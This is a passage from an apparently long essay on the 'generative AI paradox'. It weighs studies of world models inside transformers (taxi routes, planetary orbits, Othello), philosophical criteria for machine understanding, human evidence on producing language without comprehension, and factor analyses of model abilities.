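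A model may therefore have knowledge that it can use to generate images but not to answer questions. It could fail a question about a picture because its understanding side had discarded a detail that its generation side kept. Ru and colleagues tested this by training three of the models to use the generation-side code when answering questions. All three scored higher on all five benchmarks than they did after ordinary training on the same questions, with average gains of 3.6 to 6.0 percentage points. On a test of fine visual detail, BAGEL scored 47% with the extra code and 39% without it.

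But "knowledge" may be too strong a word for what they found. In at least four of the six models, the generation-side code comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress pictures and rebuild them. Such a code has to change when a duck disappears from a picture, just as an image file does, but it needn't represent how many ducks are left. The control pictures also keep every shape intact, so a code that is sensitive to shapes in general would respond more to most of the meaningful edits than to the controls, whether or not it captured their meaning. A better control would include changes of shape that don't affect the meaning.

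The training results fit this more modest reading. The extra code contained the details, but BAGEL had to learn to use them. When the researchers gave it the code and rewarded only correct answers, it scored 65% on one benchmark, below the 74% it reached without the code. Its score rose to 80% only after they added training that favoured the code for the right picture over the code for an unrelated one.

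### A taxi model and its map

Vafa and colleagues' study of taxi routes is the best-known evidence that a generator can produce good output without a coherent world model. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, then generated routes between places where real taxi rides had started and ended. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with street lengths randomly varied to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

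All three models predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and the first found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, the map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors in the routes couldn't explain this, because adding random errors at the same rate to correct routes gave a much more accurate map.

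The models also performed badly on detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% of turns replaced, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model was much more robust and still completed 51% of routes with three quarters of its turns replaced.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same models' internal activations and reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model. They could identify the current intersection from its activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. A probe trained to predict where a turn leads was right for 89% of legal turns at intersections left out of its training data.

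The model also used this map. In 200 test scenes, the researchers edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. The model then chose the right move from the new intersection in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

The model's mistakes came mostly from losing track of the taxi's location. At each step, it has only 1,600 numbers to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. In the map-reconstruction test, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. When a ride had gone on for a long time and was still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and the pattern for another intersection could dominate. The model might then choose a turn that was legal at that other intersection but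 not at the taxi's location.

Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection with the same destination. The model's activations encoded the right intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the consistency test. The failures arose later, as the continuations led into long and unfamiliar rides, so a low compression score does not necessarily mean that the model failed to encode the intersection. Strengthening the correct position signal after every move raised the share of fully legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69.

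For the two shortest-path models, Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion still holds. The table combines the two studies.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Intersections readable inside the model | Long rides with no illegal turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 71.7% |
| Shortest paths with variations | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 17.1% | 74.7% |
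| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 99.6% | 91.5% |

The models that produced the best routes therefore had the least accurate maps. Shortest paths leave out many possible turns, so a model trained on them can do well without representing those turns. The random-walk model had to predict which turns were possible at almost every intersection. As with Othello, an accurate world model seems to have been useful for predicting varied training data, but not for predicting skilled examples alone. The random-walk model was also trained on about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-path model, but the model trained on routes with variations had about 11 times as many, and its map was hardly better than the shortest-path model's.

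Vafa and colleagues also found inconsistencies in large language models. GPT-4 solved every one of their puzzles about three people in three seats. But its compression score was only 0.21, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set but not the other. The taxi results are a reason for caution in interpreting this score. An inconsistent answer could come from a poor representation of the seats or from a failure to use a good one, and nobody has looked inside GPT-4 to see which it was.

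### Predicting motion without its laws

Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer would make the same advance, and trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

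They then trained the model a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. Their reasoning was that if the model already represented the quantities in this law, it should learn to predict forces from a few examples. It did so poorly. The researchers also searched for the formula that best described its predictions in five different samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all wrong, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

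*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the model started training with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, its representation of position was too rough to compute distances accurately. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from building up.

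The model still didn't favour Newton's approach until they limited how much of the past it could see. For short time steps, Newton's laws imply that a planet's next position depends only on its last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r(t) is the position at time t, Δt is the time step, and a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. A model given only two positions has to compute the acceleration. When Liu and colleagues trained such a model, a probe could read the force from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When the model was given 100 positions, the R² for force was only about 0.9, but a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998.

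The second model seems to have fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, and it predicted more accurately than the first. So good predictions of orbits don't require Newton's law, but this model still had a world model like Kepler's. Liu and colleagues expect one like Newton's to work better in situations unlike the training data. They didn't test this or repeat the experiment in which the model had to learn about forces from a few examples. Even if a probe can read a force from the model, the model may not be able to use it for a new task.

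Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortfall in Othello. They took models that had learned to predict moves and trained them further to predict the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors but still allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. Vafa and colleagues concluded that models tend to group positions by which moves are legal next. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the random-walk taxi model, but that model also had an accurate map. The grouping protected it against mistakes, because if it confused two intersections with the same legal turns, its next turn was still legal.

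Realistic appearance is a poor guide to whether a video generator follows physical laws. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 scenes involving things like liquids, collisions and magnets, and had generators continue them. On a scale where a second real take of the same scene would score 100%, the best generator scored about 30%. OpenAI's Sora made the videos that were hardest to tell from real ones, but scored only about 10%. Sora was somewhat disadvantaged because it started from a single frame, while the best generator was given several, which showed how things were moving. These generators date from 2024, and the test measures only their output. Gupta and Pruthi point out that developers call video generators "world models" because their output looks physically consistent, which is different from representing objects and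 laws internally.

### The same picture from different networks

Even perfect output doesn't determine what is inside a network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred these networks by picking the pictures they liked, which the software then varied, and one of the resulting pictures was a skull.

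Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same structure as the bred skull network and trained it in the usual way, from random weights, to reproduce the picture. The two skulls looked identical. Drawing each neuron's activity across all the pixels as a picture shows how each network builds up its result. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and separate neurons handled the outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only in the final layer.

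In the bred network, changing certain single weights moved the mouth up or down or made the skull wink, while changing weights in the trained network mostly smeared the picture or broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because it mixes things that should be separate.

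They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at creating new things and at learning. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. A model with a single procedure for adding would give the same total for both.

The skull is a limited analogy, however. The network was trained on every pixel it would ever have to draw, so nothing rewarded it for finding a rule that extended to new cases. Language models constantly receive new sentences and can't store an answer for each. A 2026 study described by Queloz and Beckmann also gives direct evidence that ordinary training can produce shared procedures. It found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours.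 To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6, gets 14, and converts the result to February.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tested small transformers on sequences that combined five independent processes. Representing every combination of the five would take 242 dimensions, while representing each process separately takes only 10. The transformers learned to represent them separately. The skull therefore shows that a network can produce perfect output from fractured representations, but not that this is typical. To prevent fracture, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a second network during training that has to reconstruct the first one's representations, which is meant to make them more unified.

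### Criteria for understanding based on mechanisms

Some philosophers now use findings like these to define understanding for machines. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands some property of a target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable link to the target, and supports reliable prediction. A regularity counts as real if its description is shorter than a list of the data and predicts much better than chance. Understanding on this account comes in degrees, from none in a system that only memorises to a lot in one whose compact model predicts well across many conditions.

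Freeborn thinks deep-learning systems often meet this standard, but in a fractured way. They rely on many locally reliable pieces rather than a few general principles, and their internal variables often don't match the natural ones. The orbit model that encoded ellipses would count as understanding the paths planets take, but not why they take them.

Queloz and Beckmann set conditions that separate having a good representation from using it. The model needs what they call sound circuitry, internal structure that matches the relevant structure of the subject closely enough to give correct results. It must also use that circuitry reliably and in the right cases, and the circuitry must control the output. The shortest-path taxi models fail the first condition. The random-walk model has a sound map but doesn't use it reliably on long rides. A unified model would also fail, at least for answering,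 if its generation side encoded a detail that never reached its answers.

They argue that people who rely on models need to know this. Suppose a doctor asks a model about an unusual case. The model could have scored 95% on a medical benchmark by using shortcuts that happen to work on the benchmark. Checking its record on similar cases doesn't rule this out, because which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which is what the doctor wants to find out.

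Queloz and Beckmann reject the word "fractured", because duplicate mechanisms can be useful. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completes a sentence with the right person's name, several components copy the name, and if researchers disable one, others compensate. In another study, twenty searches for the part of GPT-2 responsible for a task found several sets of connections that overlapped little, each of which could do the task alone. Kumar and colleagues would see this duplication as waste and a sign of poor structure. The two views conflict only partly, because duplicates make a model more robust when they agree but could produce errors like GPT-3's total for the birds when they disagree.

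These criteria are hard to apply. A probe finds only what researchers think to look for, and tracing one answer doesn't show what a model will do on the next. Manhattan's street map and Newton's law are easy cases because researchers know the correct structure in advance, whereas nobody has a comparable account of what makes a short story good.

Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model isn't enough for understanding, because tracking objects and predicting what happens to them falls short of what people mean by the word. They don't claim that AI models can't understand. One of their examples is a computer made of falling dominoes, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined. It tests whether a number is prime, and one stretch of dominoes falls only if it finds a divisor. When the input is 641, that stretch never falls. A world model of the dominoes could predict this and trace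 it back from domino to domino, but the best explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't a fact about any domino.

Gupta and Pruthi argue that if a world model can include abstract facts such as primality, the idea becomes so broad that it explains less and is harder to refute. This is a fair criticism of the term, but it matters less for the experiments. Claude's features for preeclampsia also represent something the prompt never mentioned, and researchers tested their role by suppressing them. They could look for a primality feature in the same way.

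Their example of mathematical proof is harder to answer. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still don't feel they understand it until they see why the steps come in that order. In 1990 Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is the sum of 4 and 9. Many mathematicians can verify it easily but struggle to explain why its central construction is natural to try. The program that checks Lean proofs is an extreme case, since it tracks every step correctly but doesn't represent the purpose of any. Finding a map of valid steps inside a model that produces a proof therefore wouldn't show whether the model also represents the reasons for choosing those steps.

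Gupta and Pruthi's last example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi argue that someone who can picture the jumps but doesn't know what they were introduced to explain doesn't understand the theory as the solution to a problem. This standard is demanding, and many students who use Bohr's model correctly in exams wouldn't meet it either.

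## How people produce good work, with and without comprehension

The generative AI paradox depends on the premise that people must understand a kind of work before they can do it well. West and colleagues based this premise largely on earlier research, some of it on expertise. If people often produce good work without understanding it, a model that does the same is less unusual than the hypothesis implies.

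### Evidence that understanding comes first

Toddlers understand many more words than they say. Bell (1999) used a standard vocabulary checklist for five children aged 20 to 23 months. Each child understood 203 to 337 words but said only 50 to 207. On average, the children said fewer than half of the words they understood.

Children also understand some grammar very early. *Production before comprehension in the emergence of transitive constructions* (Cannizzaro and Hendriks, 2020) describes an experiment in which 17-month-olds saw two videos side by side while a voice asked "Where is Cookie Monster washing Big Bird?" The children looked more at the video in which Cookie Monster did the washing, although few children of that age can say such a sentence. Comprehension can even develop without speech. *Is Language Acquired Through Imitation?* (Whitehurst and Vasta, 1975) cites the case of a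 boy who was physically unable to speak but understood complex grammar.

The boy's case shows that people can understand language without producing it, but it doesn't support the premise that they can't produce language without understanding it. The toddlers' vocabularies are weak evidence for that premise too, because one ability can come before another without making it possible. Half-trained language models could also check a fact before they could state it.

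Research on expertise raises a similar doubt. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4, but the master lost this advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. Fernand Gobet, whom West and colleagues cite, later found with Simon that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards. In Gobet's account, masters have learned tens of thousands of patterns, many of them linked to suitable moves. Their knowledge clearly supports their play, but much of it is memorised, and it is hard to separate what they have memorised from an understanding of why the moves are good.

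### How understanding guides the work

People learn from far fewer examples than language models do, so they have to work out much of what they need. Whitehurst and Vasta point out that children have never heard most of their own sentences in full. A child who says "The doggy goed home" has probably worked out how English forms the past tense and applied the rule to an irregular verb, rather than copied an adult.

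People can learn a general rule from a few examples. Whitehurst and Vasta describe a 1968 experiment with a girl with an intellectual disability, who received food and praise for naming objects correctly. After the experimenters taught her the plurals of several objects, she began to form the plurals of new ones without help. The experimenters then reversed the rewards, and she started using the plural for single objects, including new ones. She learned a general rule both times, and the reward determined which one, as it does when developers train models.

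Longer work also needs a plan. In the 1980s Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished two ways of writing an essay. Most schoolchildren use the one the researchers called knowledge telling. They write down a relevant idea that comes to mind, use it as a cue for the next one, and stop when they run out. Skilled writers more often decide what the text has to achieve, notice where the draft falls short, and sometimes change their minds about the subject as a result.

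Understanding helps at each of these points. If a novelist decides that the plot of her house-building story depends on there being only one design, she knows she has to cut an earlier mention of years of sketching. Even if that sentence reads well, she sees the problem because she knows what it implies and what she wants the story to do. The MFA-trained readers who explained what an image contributed to a passage could use the same judgement on their own drafts.

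Knowledge telling is closer to how a language model writes, since each token becomes part of the context for the next. But the resemblance is only partial, because Claude had an internal representation of the word "rabbit" before it began the line that ended with it, which is more planning than many schoolchildren do.

### Repeating a sentence without understanding it

The classic evidence against the premise comes from a 1963 study by Colin Fraser, Ursula Bellugi and Roger Brown. They tested three-year-olds on ten grammatical contrasts, such as "The girl shows the dog the cat" versus "The girl shows the cat the dog". In one task, the children repeated the sentences. In another, they heard a sentence and pointed to the matching picture. In the third, they heard both sentences, saw both pictures, and described whichever picture the experimenter pointed to.

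On all ten contrasts, the children did best at repeating and worst at describing. Whitehurst and Vasta report that a 1967 replication, with children aged two to six and older children with intellectual disabilities, found the same order. So children could repeat grammar they didn't yet understand but, as the premise implies, they understood grammar better than they could use it in their own speech.

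The second finding didn't hold up well. In *Control of grammar in imitation, comprehension, and production*, Fernald (1972) reanalysed the experiment and found that the scoring had inflated the number of errors in the describing task. When he repeated the study without this flaw, comprehension and production scores no longer differed significantly.

The finding about imitation is narrower than it may seem. A child can repeat a short sentence from immediate memory, but not a longer one. Asked to repeat "John who cried came to my party", one child said "John cried and he came to my party". She had understood the sentence and rebuilt it in her own grammar. In another study that Whitehurst and Vasta discuss, five children's unprompted imitations of adults were no more grammatically advanced than the rest of their speech.

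Researchers also disagree about why children imitate. According to Snow, many child language specialists have seen imitation as a fallback for children who can't follow what someone is saying. Whitehurst and Vasta propose instead that children first understand a construction, then imitate its form with different words, and finally use it spontaneously. If they are right, imitation helps children say things using constructions they already understand.

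### Speaking correctly before listening correctly

Some children make up correct sentences of their own but misinterpret similar ones, which imitation doesn't easily explain. Hendriks, de Hoop and Lamers treat this as a puzzle for the view that a person has one grammar that works the same way for producing and understanding sentences.

In a 1975 study, English-speaking children between 20 and 32 months old acted out sentences with toys. They got sentences like "The boat is pulling the girl" right only about half the time, because they often had the girl pull the boat. When they described such scenes themselves, they put the words in the right order more than 80% of the time.

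Cannizzaro and Hendriks repeated the comparison with 32 Dutch children, using pictures of animals and vehicles pushing or pulling one another. The children heard a sentence and pointed to one of two pictures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a separate task, the children described a picture to a hand puppet whose eyes were closed. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the sentences translated.

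| Example of sentence type | Two-year-olds, pointing | Three-year-olds, pointing | Three-year-olds, describing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is pushing the bus | 72% | 79% | 96% |
| The cow is pushing the dog | 40% | 73% | 93% |
| The bus is pushing the car | 54% | 71% | 88% |
| The car is pushing the cow | 48% | 54% | 92% |
| All types | 54% | 70% | 92% |

Cannizzaro and Hendriks explain the difference by two preferences that can conflict, one for naming the actor first and the other for interpreting a living thing as acting on a lifeless one. A child describing a picture can see that the car is pushing the cow, so she only has to order the words. A child who hears the sentence has to decide which is pushing, and she will choose the cow if her preference for living actors is stronger. Adults have the same preferences, but the one for word order is stronger.

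This explanation fits the three-year-olds' results fairly well but the two-year-olds' less well, because the younger children did no better than guessing on sentences like "The cow pushes the dog", where both animals are alive and only word order shows which one is pushing. The two-year-olds described 81% of the pictures correctly, but that figure comes from only five children who produced enough usable sentences, and they may have been the best talkers.

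Critics of the earlier studies argued that acting out a sentence with toys is hard for reasons other than comprehension, and that correct speech may consist of memorised phrases. To test the first objection, Cannizzaro and Hendriks also tracked the children's eyes while they only watched the pictures and listened. The children showed no better understanding through their gaze than through their pointing. The choice of task may still matter, because in earlier experiments by Cannizzaro, three-year-olds who acted out similar sentences were right 83% and 92% of the time, well above the 70% for pointing, which was supposed to be easier.

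According to *A closer look at pronoun comprehension*, four-year-olds use "her" and "herself" appropriately, but in many studies children up to age seven have interpreted pronouns like "her" no better than chance. Shown a bear touching herself next to a girl, they may agree that "the bear is touching her". They rarely take "herself" to mean someone else. Hendriks's explanation is that a speaker only has to choose the right word for what she means, while a listener who hears "her" also has to work out that the speaker would have said "herself" if she had meant that.

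This gap shrinks in easier conditions. *Preschoolers’ comprehension of pronouns and reflexives* found that four-year-olds' eye movements, but not their answers to questions, showed they were beginning to interpret pronouns correctly. Among 83 Dutch children aged four to six, the difficulty disappeared when the preceding sentences made clear who the pronoun referred to.

Even if the gap is real, these children know what they are trying to say. The child who describes the car pushing the cow has just seen it happen and could presumably say which was pushing. GPT-4, by contrast, failed questions about what its own stories meant. The children therefore show that people can produce a correct sentence without being able to interpret it when someone else says it, but not that people can write a coherent story without knowing what happens in it.

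### Producing a word without recognising it

Adults sometimes fail tests that ask them to select words they can produce. In 1973 Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson had people study pairs of words such as "whisky" and "WATER", and asked them to remember the word in capitals. The participants then saw a different cue, such as "lake", and wrote down six words it brought to mind, often including "water". When asked to circle the words they had studied, they recognised only 24% of the studied words they had written. Yet when they later saw the original cues, they recalled 63% of the studied words.

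At least 13 participants wrote down "water" in response to a new cue, but none recognised it as a word they had learned earlier. The usual explanation is that they had learned it as something to drink and then produced it as something to swim in. *Encoding specificity revisited* tested this by varying how closely the two contexts matched. Recognition ranged from 27% to 53%, depending partly on how well the meanings matched and partly on how closely the words in the original pair were related.

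The effect extends to general knowledge. *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory* (Muter, 1978) reports an experiment in which 54 students read a list of 32 surnames, half of them famous, and circled the ones they thought were famous. Later the students tried to supply the same surnames from a first name and a short description. They had failed to circle 53.4% of the names they later supplied correctly.

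In *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning* (1984), Muter found an important limit to this effect by giving 24 students a similar test with both common and rare surnames. They failed to recognise about 35% of the common names they later recalled, but only 1.4% of the rare ones. Someone who sees "Cooper" may think of a neighbour, and remember the novelist only when the cue mentions James Fenimore and *The Last of the Mohicans*, while "Kierkegaard" suggests only one person. The students still knew who Cooper was, but the surname alone didn't bring him to mind. BAGEL's failures to draw things it could work out in words may be similar, since its success also depended on how it approached the question.

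In these experiments people had time to forget or to think of something else. Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021), in *Recallable but not recognizable*, removed the delay. Students studied 24 words, then saw cues, half of them closely associated with words from the list. They answered each cue with a studied word if they could, or otherwise with the first word that came to mind, and then immediately said whether that word was old or new. They said that 22% of the studied words they had just produced were new. In another group, which produced words without cues, the figure was 7%.

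The difference probably comes from the cues. Even people who hadn't studied the list would answer these cues with the target word 58% of the time on average. A student could therefore give the right word because it was the most probable response, without remembering that she had studied it. Recordings of brain activity in later experiments supported this, showing signs of conscious recollection only when students produced words they went on to recognise.

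Ozubko and colleagues also ran the test without asking whether each word was old or new, and the students produced about as many studied words as before. So some correct answers in an ordinary memory test probably come from association alone, and an examiner who sees only the answers can't tell which. Producing words by association is close to how a language model picks its words. However, the students forgot only that the word had been on a list and still knew what it meant.

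### Improving a wheel without understanding it better

Groups of people can improve a technology that none of them understands well. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports on an experiment that Maxime Derex and his colleagues published in 2019. They wanted to know whether small improvements over generations could have made tools such as bows very good, without anyone working out why the improvements helped.

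French university students, in 14 chains of five, each had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as quickly as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. Moving the weights closer to the axle makes a wheel easier to spin, and placing them off-centre can give it a faster start. Before starting, each student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Each student could earn more if both she and the next student did well.

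After their attempts, the students took a test of understanding, in which they predicted the faster wheel in each of ten pairs. On their last attempt, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or a descent of about 29 seconds. The fifth students averaged 145.7 metres per hour, or about 25 seconds, close to the best possible time of about 23 seconds. Test scores hardly changed, from 4.6 out of 10 for the first students to 4.5 for the fifth.

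In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for their successors. This didn't make the wheels improve faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both relevant factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better but the other worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

The students had a basic grasp of the wheel and generally avoided arrangements that would make it worse in both respects. Without this grasp, 25 attempts might not have been enough. Olivier Morin, a researcher who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that an imperfect understanding is still an understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random". The experiment is therefore evidence that people can produce a near-optimal wheel without a good theory, but not that they can do so with no understanding at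 all.

It also shows how output can mislead. Anyone who saw only the wheels would conclude that the fifth students understood them much better than the first. But each student had seen every attempt measured on the track and kept the better arrangements. Training on verifiable rewards uses the same kind of selection, with an automatic check in place of the track. It allows far more attempts, so it can depend less on good initial guesses, although the model must still succeed sometimes.

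### Winning at Scrabble in an unfamiliar language

Nigel Richards won the French-language Scrabble world championship in 2015 without being able to hold a conversation in French. A New Zealander who had already won several English-language world titles, he had reportedly spent about nine weeks memorising the French list of some 386,000 words. He won the French title again in 2018 and the Spanish title in 2024, when he lost only one of 24 games.

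In Scrabble, much as in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, a language is a set of valid strings. A player who knows which strings are valid gains almost nothing from knowing what they mean. Richards also has to recognise invalid words, so he would probably do very well on a selective test of French spelling, but he would probably fail a test on the meanings of the words he had played.

Yet he understands what he is doing. To win, he has to weigh the points for a move against the letters he keeps and the openings he gives his opponent, and he understands these trade-offs as well as anyone alive. His case is an exception to the premise only if the work in question is French. It fits the premise if the work is Scrabble, because his deep knowledge of the game supports his play. Claims about models are ambiguous in the same way. For example, a model may have mastered the form of a summary without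 understanding the events that the summary describes.

### Which form of the premise survives

In each of these exceptions, something else made up for the missing comprehension. The children who repeated sentences had just heard them, and the students who produced words they didn't recognise had strong cues. Richards had memorised a word list, and the wheel builders had their predecessors' best results and a track that timed every attempt. The children who described pictures correctly differed in that they understood the scene and lacked only a reliable way to interpret other people's sentences about it.

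Language models have far more of these substitutes for comprehension. A three-year-old can copy only a short sentence from immediate memory, but pretraining lets a model imitate whole genres. Much of the text it imitates also records improvements people made over generations, so a model that reproduces a good recipe may be like the fifth student in a chain, who starts from wheels that others have already improved. Reinforcement learning can then add many more rounds of trial and selection.

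The human cases show that imitation, memory and selection can replace comprehension in some kinds of work, but not that they do so in a model. Training changes a model's weights and may build internal structure, like the map inside the random-walk taxi model. A model that has learned to predict sentences has had to learn much more than a list like the one Richards memorised, which won't help him understand French sentences.

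People sometimes produce work without first understanding it. But they plausibly do need a basic understanding of what a piece of work is about when they can't copy it, haven't memorised enough to assemble it, and can't easily test many versions. A new novel or legal argument usually meets all these conditions, which may be why it seems so natural to assume that understanding always comes first. The evidence that people need understanding in these cases is mostly indirect, because nobody can take away a skilled writer's understanding to see whether her work suffers.

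This narrower premise also requires less than tests of models sometimes do, since it doesn't imply that a person can state the principles behind her work, recognise it in every context, or judge other people's work of the same kind. West and colleagues conclude that models may be a counterpoint to human intelligence "rather than a parallel", but people's uneven abilities provide some parallels. They assume that people could easily answer questions about their own work, but a student who had just built one of the fastest wheels couldn't easily explain why it was fast.

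## What model output shows about model intelligence

People routinely infer from good work that the person who produced it has related abilities, but the wheel builders are an exception. A teacher who reads a good essay on the French Revolution assumes that the student can also explain the argument, correct a mistake in it and extend it to another revolution. The essay doesn't show these abilities directly, so the teacher relies on experience of other students, in whom they usually go together with writing a good essay.

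Reading and writing ability are strongly but imperfectly linked in people. In 2024 Kim and colleagues combined 395 studies and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two. If both abilities follow a bell curve, a student who writes better than average has about a 76% chance of also reading better than average. Narrower skills can be almost perfectly correlated. In *On the relationship between word reading ability and spelling ability*, Treiman, Hulslander and colleagues (2024) estimated a correlation of 0.96 between reading words and spelling them in 1,116 children, after allowing for measurement error. Whether we can similarly infer a model's reading ability from its essay depends on how closely these abilities are correlated in models.

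### How abilities correlate across models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying scores that would account for such correlations. In people, the largest factor, called the general factor, typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores.

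*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) applied the method to 591 models and 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history and common sense. Test scores were more closely correlated in models than in people, with an average correlation of 0.73 compared with 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores.

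The tests themselves may explain much of the difference. Models can answer hundreds of questions without tiring, so their scores contain little of the random error that lowers correlations. The model tests also covered a narrower range, with nothing on spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac consider these explanations separately and find neither sufficient, but the two together might be. The verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, and correcting for the random error that Ilić and Gignac suggest is typical in practice would raise this to about 0.74.

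Later studies also found a dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which measures creativity in six domains, the figure was 81.5% across 83 models.

Scores can share a general factor even if no single ability causes them all. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age, and newer models have likewise improved at almost everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, but 77% after he removed the trend over time. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is often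 a proxy for model size, measured by the number of weights. When he fitted a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved.

One early study found a division close to the one between generation and understanding. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Krakauer suggests that abilities have been separating again since reasoning models arrived, because the general factor's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64%. However, the second figure comes from only four models. I calculate that, under the simplest assumption of random scores, four unrelated tests given to four models would produce a largest factor of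 around 60%.

### Why abilities can come apart within one model

A correlation between two tasks across models shows whether the models rank similarly on both, not how well any of them does. Suppose three models write acceptable summaries 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and answer questions about summaries correctly 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but every model scores 20 points lower on answering than on writing. If people who write acceptable summaries 70% of the time answer 90% of the questions correctly, an examiner who expects the same of the second model will overestimate its score on the questions by 40 points.

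The correlation also does not show that the two abilities draw on the same knowledge. Larger models could be better at both writing and explaining even if, within each model, success at one on a given question did not predict success at the other. A good answer from such a model would not be evidence that it could explain the answer. BAGEL came close to this on world knowledge, where a correct picture hardly made a correct answer in words more likely.

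Psychologists face the same problem with people. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) note in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that people who respond faster also tend to be more accurate, but each person makes more mistakes when hurrying. The paper also describes simulations in which each person varied over time along two, three or four dimensions, yet a single factor still fitted the differences between people. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* warns that a structure found by comparing people may describe no individual.

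Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology and found that their abilities were uneven. In one test, a model had to complete a grid of letter patterns, either by choosing from eight options or by writing the missing pattern. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which ran without extended reasoning, were about equally good at choosing (54% and 56%) but 22 points apart at writing (60.5% and 38.5%). Small groups of nine people averaged 43% when choosing and 44% when writing.

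Another test involved finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes needlessly. The hard part for people was remembering their moves, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see a record of them. The models always had this record, but several scored near zero on the hard version when the boxes were shown only as an image.

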